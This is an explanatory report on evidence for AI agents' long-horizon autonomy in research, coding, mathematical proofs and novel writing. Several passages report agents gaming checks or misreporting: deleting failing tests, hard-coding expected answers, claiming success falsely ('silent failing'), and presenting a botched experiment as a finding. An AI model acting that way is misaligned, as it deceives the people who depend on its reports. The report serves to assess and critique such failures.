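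In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, because a system can complete some multi-day tasks with direction and still fail most shorter ones without it.

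### Code changes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published similar data in October in its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and concluded that parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September involved minimal human input, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. For the other 88% or so, a person had to steer the work or contribute to it. If a developer tells an agent what to change, reads the result and asks for two corrections, the agent may have written every line, but it didn't do the job independently. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much work it can take over.

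The 88% isn't a failure rate either. It doesn't measure how much help each change needed, and some developers may have stepped in out of habit or because company rules required it.

Agents can also speed up work that they can't do alone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers now undo a third fewer code changes because of bugs and other problems (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the recent jump in its models' abilities to AI that helps build better AI (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, unless a lot changed in between or the two use different standards.

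### Are real-world time horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam compares these figures with an extrapolation from METR's tests. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five-point increase on Epoch AI's index of model capability. By his calculation, extending this relationship to newer models gives a horizon 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google, which implies almost 9 hours for OpenAI's agents and about 6 for Google's. He says the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

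Part of the gap probably comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that METR would list as 160 minutes could count as 16 minutes at OpenAI. Dividing by ten would reduce the gaps to factors of only 3 and 4, though Naam correctly objects that ten is much less than 33. The right correction could be anywhere between one and ten. Random errors in the estimates would also shorten the 80% horizon, as they can in METR's data.

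Unclear requests could have an even bigger effect. Suppose an agent's success rate on clear requests halves with every ten hours of human work a task requires. Its 50% horizon is then 10 hours and its 80% horizon is 3.2 hours. If 15% of all requests fail at any length because the researcher forgot to mention something essential, the 50% horizon falls to 7.7 hours and the 80% horizon to 52 minutes. If 20% of requests failed for this reason, the 80% horizon would be zero, however capable the agent was.

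Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. He doesn't mention adjusting the nine-minute figure for Google, so it may be too low.

Whether unclear requests should count depends on what is being measured. They are part of any real job, and a good employee deals with them by asking. An agent that guesses wrong has failed its user, even if it could have done the work. But such failures are weak evidence of whether it can stay on track for many hours. A human colleague's success rate on the same requests would be a useful comparison, but neither company's published figures include one.

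Agents can also lack context that people in the organisation have. A researcher may know from last week's meeting that a dataset is faulty, while the agent has only the request and the files it can open. METR's self-contained tasks don't include this difficulty.

The claim that the gap is widening depends a lot on the choice of 80%. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups of tasks, and draw METR's kind of curve through the success rates for each month. The results are rough, because they rest on two points per curve:

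| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |

By this calculation, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. METR found slightly faster growth for models since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days. The 80% values are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the two groups. Changes in what researchers delegated could also have distorted the growth in either horizon.

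In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania accepts Naam's comparison as a sign that graphs of benchmark progress can mislead. The main evidence on the other side is METR's study of Anthropic, which came out before Naam's post. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had some of the key findings redacted, which makes this hard to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

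METR's finding and Naam's horizons can both be right. Agents that are reliable only for minutes can still speed researchers up a lot if the researchers can split their work into short tasks and run many agents at once. Naam notes that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. A 33-fold gap would take five, or about 22 months at METR's recent pace, though Naam doubts that agents will improve that fast at real work.

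Naam's figures are a reasonable rough guide for someone who wants to be fairly sure a request will work. They are weaker evidence that the models are dozens of times less capable than METR's tests suggest, because much of the difference could come from the estimates of task length and the requests.

### Work compared with a professional's

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing agents on its own work, which it already knew how to judge. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch AI graded them with the criteria it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

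In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They say that Epoch AI would have rejected the models' work on each of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria.

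The failures came more from poor judgment than from losing track of a long task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but crammed too much information into its chart. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

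*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in the November follow-up either. This result slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing the test even as AI takes over more of the work.

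Models show a similar gap between partial and complete success on other office work. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated projects lasting several weeks, models work from thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model can do much of a task well and still fail this standard. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each of them 85% of the time, it would meet all 20 only about 4% of the time.

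The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a client would accept it.

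When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects (Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, describes the launch). By July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave these figures:

| Model | Projects done as well as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
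| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. An earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the current rate is probably higher.

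Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better harnesses. The three newest models in the table had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety found that the reviewer improved results because agents tend to overrate their own work.

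In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Fable 5 did much better than the older models at redesigning an engagement ring, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked amateurish.

The fake bathroom picture also shows why grading is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. It accepted far too many projects from newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people accepted 6.25%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. OpenAI's figures also depend on an AI classifier. Coding tasks leave clearer evidence of success, such as a training run that starts, so the classifier's error may be much smaller. The risk of error is still a reason to trust the direction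 of OpenAI's trend more than the exact percentages.

Agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took professionals longer, and if anything did slightly better. They finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Across work this varied, the kind of task matters more than its length, so a single time horizon can't describe what an agent can do.

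### Agents that work for days

Some companies already let agents work alone for much longer than you would expect from Naam's horizons. At Monks, the advertising and technology business of S4 Capital, some runs last 36 to 48 hours unsupervised, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Most of this work is coding on the company's own software.

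Before a run starts, staff write detailed requirements. Several agents then split up the work, test their code against the requirements and review each other's work, so they can catch many of their mistakes. Until a few months earlier, developers had to tell the agents how to divide tasks and pass work on. Wesley ter Haar, the company's chief AI and revenue officer, says current models organise this themselves.

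Ter Haar also says that the agents worked for up to two days without making mistakes. This is an executive's description of successful runs, with no count of failures, so it shows that unattended work of this length is possible in a real company but not how often it succeeds.

Agents are much less useful to Monks when it has no such requirements to test their work against. When staff ask for bold marketing ideas, the agents produce 50 in ten minutes, but perhaps five are any good. Finding those five can take staff so long that it isn't worth the trouble.

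Agents have done even worse at research without a clear test of success. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment run with the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to answer the main question behind each paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

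The logs help explain the rejections. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed course after that. They dropped promising ideas because of poor or made-up data. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it all. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results.

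## Can AI build and maintain a large codebase on its own?

Agents can now build very large programs with little human help, as long as they can reliably check whether each part is correct. They have more trouble changing software that people already depend on, because a change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. There is least evidence on whether agents can keep a codebase in good condition over months. In one test where agents kept adding to their own code, the code's quality declined in about three quarters of runs.

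### Building to a fixed specification

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor had AI agents build a web browser from scratch using OpenAI models. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agents ran for a week without human intervention, and quotes Cursor's chief executive, who wrote that the result "kind of works". *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor's account of hundreds of agents working at once and writing over a million lines of code.

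The browser could display real pages, but it made visible mistakes. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Willison's notes, describes a garbled tab name and a Google homepage with wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, helped by existing browser conformance suites, which are large collections of tests for how pages should behave. He now thought he might have been off by three years.

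A compiler from the following month did better in tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in two weeks, without internet access and for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as several widely used databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. At about ten tokens a line, the finished code is about a million tokens long. The agents wrote 140 million tokens to produce it, including reasoning, commands and code they later replaced.

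The compiler can't yet replace a standard one. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those from GCC, a long-established free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file the computer can run, were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. The code for the first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's output was over 60, so GCC compiles that code instead.

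Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. Willison quotes him in *The Claude C Compiler* as saying it looks like "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. Ege Erdil had predicted that no AI would write a compiler for a language about as complex as Rust by the end of 2025. C is a much simpler language, so this compiler doesn't refute his prediction, but it appeared only five weeks after his deadline.

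Carlini didn't tell the agents what to work on. He spent most of his effort on their environment, especially the tests, because agents work to pass the tests even when the tests check for the wrong thing. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added an automatic check to block changes that broke existing code. He tried hard to get several remaining defects fixed but only partly succeeded, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project.

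A single published success doesn't show how often agents fail. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives a better idea because it sets every model the same 25 tasks. Each task requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. The agent can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and look at some example tests. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the roughly one third that are hidden from the agent.

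Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best version got one of 2,001 tests wrong, so strictly it failed. When the full benchmark came out in July 2026, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder, though every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. One run on a large task lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

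Two to 17 weeks of work is 80 to 680 working hours, far more than the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6. One reason for the gap is that rebuilding a program suits agents unusually well. An agent can always check the original to find out what the new program should do, so it never has to guess what a customer wants. The models had also probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. But agents rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised, so Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results.

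More recent demonstrations are larger. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 in November to build a prototype operating system in an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. These features show how many parts the agents got working together, but not how often the system crashes or loses files.

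### Proofs of millions of lines

The largest codebases that agents have built are mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A Lean proof must include the obvious steps that a proof for human readers can skip, so it becomes very long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and relied on a lot of published work that nobody had yet written in Lean.

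In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. They used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library it builds on. At ten tokens a line, the proof is 130 times as long as what a current model can read at once. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave high-level directions, such as asking for a particular theorem to be finished soon.

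The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab there, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see from this tree which theorems the project still needed and which they could already use. Each theorem also had a plain-language description, so an agent could search for a result instead of proving it again. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

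That works out at about 440 lines per theorem, or a few thousand tokens. A proof too long for any model to read at once thus became tens of thousands of jobs that each fit easily into one context. In 2023, Richard Ngo had used this theorem as an example of a project that people could split into parts without anyone needing to understand the whole. The Lean proof supports his claim, but only for a project whose overall route was already known. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had already written up, and Wiles had spent years finding the original argument.

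Once agents can divide a job this well, more of them can finish it sooner. Mediasat reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents later did the same job in 30 hours, roughly nine times as fast. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to write the proof in Lean, called it an extraordinary achievement. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true.

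In another job on this scale, Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The company wasn't sure at first this would work, because the results build on one another and every connection had to stay intact. The staff imposed a loose hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks within it.

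### Why a checker matters so much

If an agent working on an ordinary program writes a function that gives the wrong answer for leap years, and no test covers that case, the mistake stays in the code and other agents build on it. Lean, by contrast, rejects a proof with a faulty step as soon as an agent submits it, so the agent can fix the step before anything depends on it. Catching most mistakes early can let an agent complete tasks many times longer than it otherwise could, as the arithmetic of error correction shows.

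A checker also lets agents rely on work they haven't read. An agent can use a theorem after reading only its statement, because Lean has already checked the proof. The statement works like the interface of the price function, except that if someone changed the output from dollars to cents, Lean would reject every proof that depended on dollars. Prove2Me therefore stores statements and proofs in separate files.

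The agents could divide the work while they were fixing hundreds of separate failing tests, because each could take a different one. When they moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini enabled each agent to look for a different bug by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, which he knew to be reliable, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down further. Halving the selection at each attempt, an agent can find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten attempts.

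A checker can only compare the work with the specification it has. If an agent writes a valid proof of the wrong statement, Lean accepts it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof might have wasted the agents' time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false. The Stacks Project is different because the definitions are part of the product. If one of them doesn't mean what the book means, the library has a defect that Lean can't detect, so someone who understands the mathematics has to find it.

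Checkers can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's core that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. But fixing a bug in one small core is much easier than checking millions of lines by hand.

Engineers use similar methods to verify chip designs, and researchers in France have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Benefit rules are written in law, which makes them easier to state exactly than most of what people want from a program. Engineers can't prove that a program meets some goals, such as making a shop's checkout page easy to use.

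### Changing a system that already exists

An agent that builds a new program can choose a structure that suits it. To change an existing program, the agent has to find the relevant code, work out what else depends on that code and follow conventions that may not be written down. Showing the agent more of the codebase can help, but it can also make its work worse.

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) examines how the amount of code a model is given affects its ability to fix bugs. More context helped when the fix depended on it. But related code that didn't cause the bug sometimes led the model away from the real fault, and for small bugs the extra context made unnecessary edits more likely. In one case, a mathematics library was inconsistent about whether zero equals a logical constant. The model wrote a small, correct fix when given the faulty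 file, but began redesigning the code speculatively when given more.

A fix can pass a project's tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its change satisfies the project's tests. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review agents' changes as if they were real submissions, and they would have refused about half of the changes that passed. LeadDev puts the share refused between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

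Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. They objected to poor code quality and to changes that broke unrelated code. Some changes also failed to do the basic job, even though they had passed the tests. Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted the agents' scores for the share of those that the reviewers rejected. According to daily.dev, the agents' adjusted scores were about half their benchmark scores.

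METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their changes in response to comments. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. But someone would then have to review each change, so the agent wouldn't be maintaining the project on its own.

The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models score much higher on coding tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3%. These scores don't show whether maintainers would accept more of the model's changes. METR found weak evidence that code quality, as judged by maintainers, improves more slowly than test scores.

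Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index is more encouraging, since success there means a client would accept the work. Anthropic reports 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. But most of those projects have little to do with maintaining code. At OpenAI, where agents work on large existing systems, they completed without help only a quarter of the tasks involving code for running finished models.

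Agents have made some very large changes when the old system could serve as the specification. Financial Express' *What coders built with Claude Fable 5 in 24 hours* (2026) says that the payments company Stripe reported migrating a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would typically take a team over two months. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a service from Python into Rust, and that the new version started about 26 times as fast.

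A migration often means making the same kind of change in thousands of places, and the program should behave the same afterwards, so the existing tests remain valid. This makes a migration much easier to divide and check than a new feature that changes only five files but requires a decision about what customers should see. Stripe's result is strong evidence that a codebase's size alone no longer prevents AI from working on it, but weaker evidence that AI can make changes that require judgment.

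### Keeping code healthy over many changes

Most software keeps changing for years after its first release, and each change can make the next one harder. Suppose a function that calculates prices has to handle discounts, then a second currency, then customers who pay no tax. An agent that adds a special case to the function each time may pass all the tests, but the function becomes so tangled that an edit to one case can break the others. If the agent copies the function instead, any later correction has to be made in every copy.

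*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures both kinds of decay: how much complexity builds up in a few places, called structural erosion, and how much of the code is redundant. Its 36 programming problems have requirements that arrive in stages, five or six per problem on average. At each stage, the agent has to extend the code it wrote earlier.

Erosion increased over the stages in 77% of runs and redundancy in 75.5%. None of the 15 agents solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed only 14.8% of the stages. These agents date from March 2026 or earlier, so the pass rate is probably outdated. Newer models may also write tidier code, but higher scores on ordinary coding tests wouldn't be evidence of that, because code can pass at every stage even as its quality declines.

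The benchmark also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects written by humans. The human code deteriorated over time too, but less often and by smaller amounts. The agents' code was 2.3 times as redundant and twice as eroded. The human projects were written to solve different problems, so the exact ratios may partly reflect differences in the kind of program.

Telling the agents to write clean code reduced the initial redundancy and erosion by up to a third, but didn't slow the decline in quality. If redundancy grew by 10% at each stage, starting with a third less would only delay the problem by a little over four stages.

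One likely reason for the redundancy is that an agent sees only part of a large codebase, so it may write a function that already exists. Carlini noticed that his agents often did this, so he assigned one to merge duplicate code. A second critiqued the design and restructured it, and a third kept the documentation up to date. He thought the finished code was reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write.

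Giving agents these jobs permanently might slow the decay in a real codebase. Carlini's project can't show whether it would, because it ran for two weeks and nobody used the compiler for daily work. Over several years, a maintainer also has to deal with users' complaints, security holes and changes in software the program relies on. An agent that keeps a program passing its original tests may not notice any of these.

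### Defects that the tests miss

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks that in most stories of agents building software unattended, the agents failed and nobody noticed. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) calls this "silent failing". An agent gets something wrong, reports success and carries on, and later work builds on the error. Agents sometimes delete a failing test or write code that returns the expected answer without computing it. He cites the browser and the C compiler as products that didn't work, and doubts that this kind of technology will ever be reliable over long runs.

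Gorman says that mutation testing usually exposes weak tests. A developer makes small deliberate mistakes in a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs its tests. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real mistake in the same place. Weak tests also inflate benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues cite research that found a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data.

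Even a large set of tests can miss a rare bug. If a bug affects one input in 5,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests have an 82% chance of missing it. But if the program handles a million requests a day, about 200 of them will go wrong.

The compiler is a poor example of a product that didn't work. It has serious gaps, but it can build Linux and a working copy of Doom, so it does most of a compiler's job. Carlini also published its defects himself, so they weren't hidden. Gorman's description fits the browser better, though its makers said only that it kind of worked.

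MirrorCode addresses cheating more directly. Epoch AI scores each program in a separate environment, where the agent can't reach the tests or the original program, and the hidden tests catch any code that only returns memorised answers. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded. An agent can't pass just by claiming to have finished, but a rebuilt program can still contain a fault that thousands of tests miss.

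The agents' Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest counterexample to Gorman's doubts about long runs, because it shows that agents can stay on course through an enormous job when every error is visible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the agents left no placeholders for unproved steps, and Lean checked the whole proof. Anthropic published the proof six weeks before Gorman's post, which doesn't discuss it.

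His objection is much stronger for ordinary software, which has no such checker. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, largely shares it. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, and he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves.

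## Can AI write a coherent novel?

AI can write a novel-length story of 100,000 words that contradicts itself only slightly more often per page near the end than a story a tenth as long. To do so, it needs software that keeps a record of the plot. Readers of AI-written books still complain of repetition, weak dialogue and poor coherence over long stretches. Blind comparisons with human writers have so far covered only short texts.

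### Why fiction is a hard case

A current model can have a whole novel in its context while it writes the last chapter. But it has no equivalent of Lean or software tests to check whether the chapter works.

A contradiction in a novel isn't always a mistake, because the narrator may be lying or the author may be preparing a twist. A novel can also be incoherent without contradicting itself. For example, if a heroine whose brother died at sea boards a ferry in chapter 20 without a second thought, readers will feel that the author has forgotten him.

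The work of keeping a story consistent also grows faster than its length. Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that characters, events and hints grow in number roughly in proportion to length, and every new passage has to fit all of them. A 10-chapter story has 45 pairs of chapters that could contradict each other, and a 40-chapter story has 780.

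### Counting contradictions

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., March 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models contradict themselves in fiction. Its 2,000 prompts each ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words, about a tenth of a novel. The model is given a premise alone, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

The benchmark covers 19 types of error in five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narration and style. In one generated story, a man has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald ones in paragraph 17. In another, a box of books is labeled as donated in 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother giving them away in the late 1970s.

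OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the judge. It goes through each story once per group of errors, picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both halves of any contradiction. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

$$\text{CED} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

A story's score is its number of errors per 10,000 words, so an 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories, which favours models that write too little. If the same model also wrote an 800-word stub with no errors, its average would fall to 1.25, even though such a short text has little room for errors. The team therefore also ranks stories by w / (1 + e), where w is the length in words and e is the number of errors. This gives the longer story 2,667 points and the stub 800.

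| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.54 | 3,724 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 |

GPT-5 had about one reported error per 11 stories. Most models did worst when given only a premise. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

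The true error rates are higher because the judge misses many errors. To test the judge, the team had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% of the planted errors (the paper gives both figures). But they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, so a careful editor might do much better.

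Most contradictions appeared before or around the middle of a story. For six of the seven error types whose positions the team examined, the original fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through, and the contradiction 34% to 49%. Contradictions about geography had the longest average gap between the two, at 31% of the story. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,800 words, or 3,700 tokens, which is a small fraction of these models' context windows.

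A long context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. More likely, the model often doesn't connect the sentence it is writing with the earlier fact, as in the ferry scene, where nothing points to the brother. Two small Qwen models were also less certain of the next word in faulty passages than elsewhere, so uncertainty might be a warning sign.

### Why longer stories scored better

In September, Wan and Chen found that this measure becomes unreliable at the length of a novel. They had the judge read complete stories by an early version of their own writing system. The score fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000, though the writing was no better. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, only 2.5 times as many in five times the text, because it can't list every contradiction in a text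 that long.

The benchmark's software makes the problem worse by counting how many of the 19 types of error occur at least once, rather than every error. A 100,000-word story therefore can't score above 1.9, however many errors it contains. When Wan and Chen counted individual contradictions instead, the two falls were smaller, at 26% and 31%.

To fix this, they judge only the end of the story. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and tell the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The earlier one can be anywhere in the book. If the brother dies in chapter 3 and turns up at the wedding in the final chapters, that counts, but a mix-up between chapters 5 and 8 doesn't. This gives the judge about the same amount of text to search for errors, however long the story is. The judge still looks for abandoned plot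 threads throughout the story.

This works only if the judge can still use facts from much earlier in the text. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with the two conflicting statements about 100,000 words apart, and their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported every one. Subtler contradictions may be harder to detect. The judge also reported contradictions in a quarter of the control passages, which had none, and it typically listed one planted contradiction under about four types. Its counts are therefore too high, but they can still be used to compare texts of different lengths.

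### Keeping a record of the story

Few models can reliably write a tenth of a novel in one response. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within 20% of a 10,000-word target on only 21% of first attempts, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, therefore has the model write one chapter at a time.

The model first plans the whole book, down to an outline with a description and target length for each chapter. It can't change this outline later. This gives the system some of its consistency, but it also means the model can't rework the plot if it has a better idea in chapter 25, as a human novelist could.

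For each chapter, the model sees the original request, the outline and a record of the story so far, but none of the earlier text. The record has three parts:

- a current description of each character, including where they are, what they want and what they know
- past events that aren't in the outline but may matter later
- promises that the story still has to keep, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question

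In the novel about the drowned brother, the model might record his death as an event in chapter 3 and add a promise that the heroine's fear of the sea must matter later. When the model writes the ferry scene, that promise is already in its context. This helps only if the model identified in chapter 3 that the death would matter.

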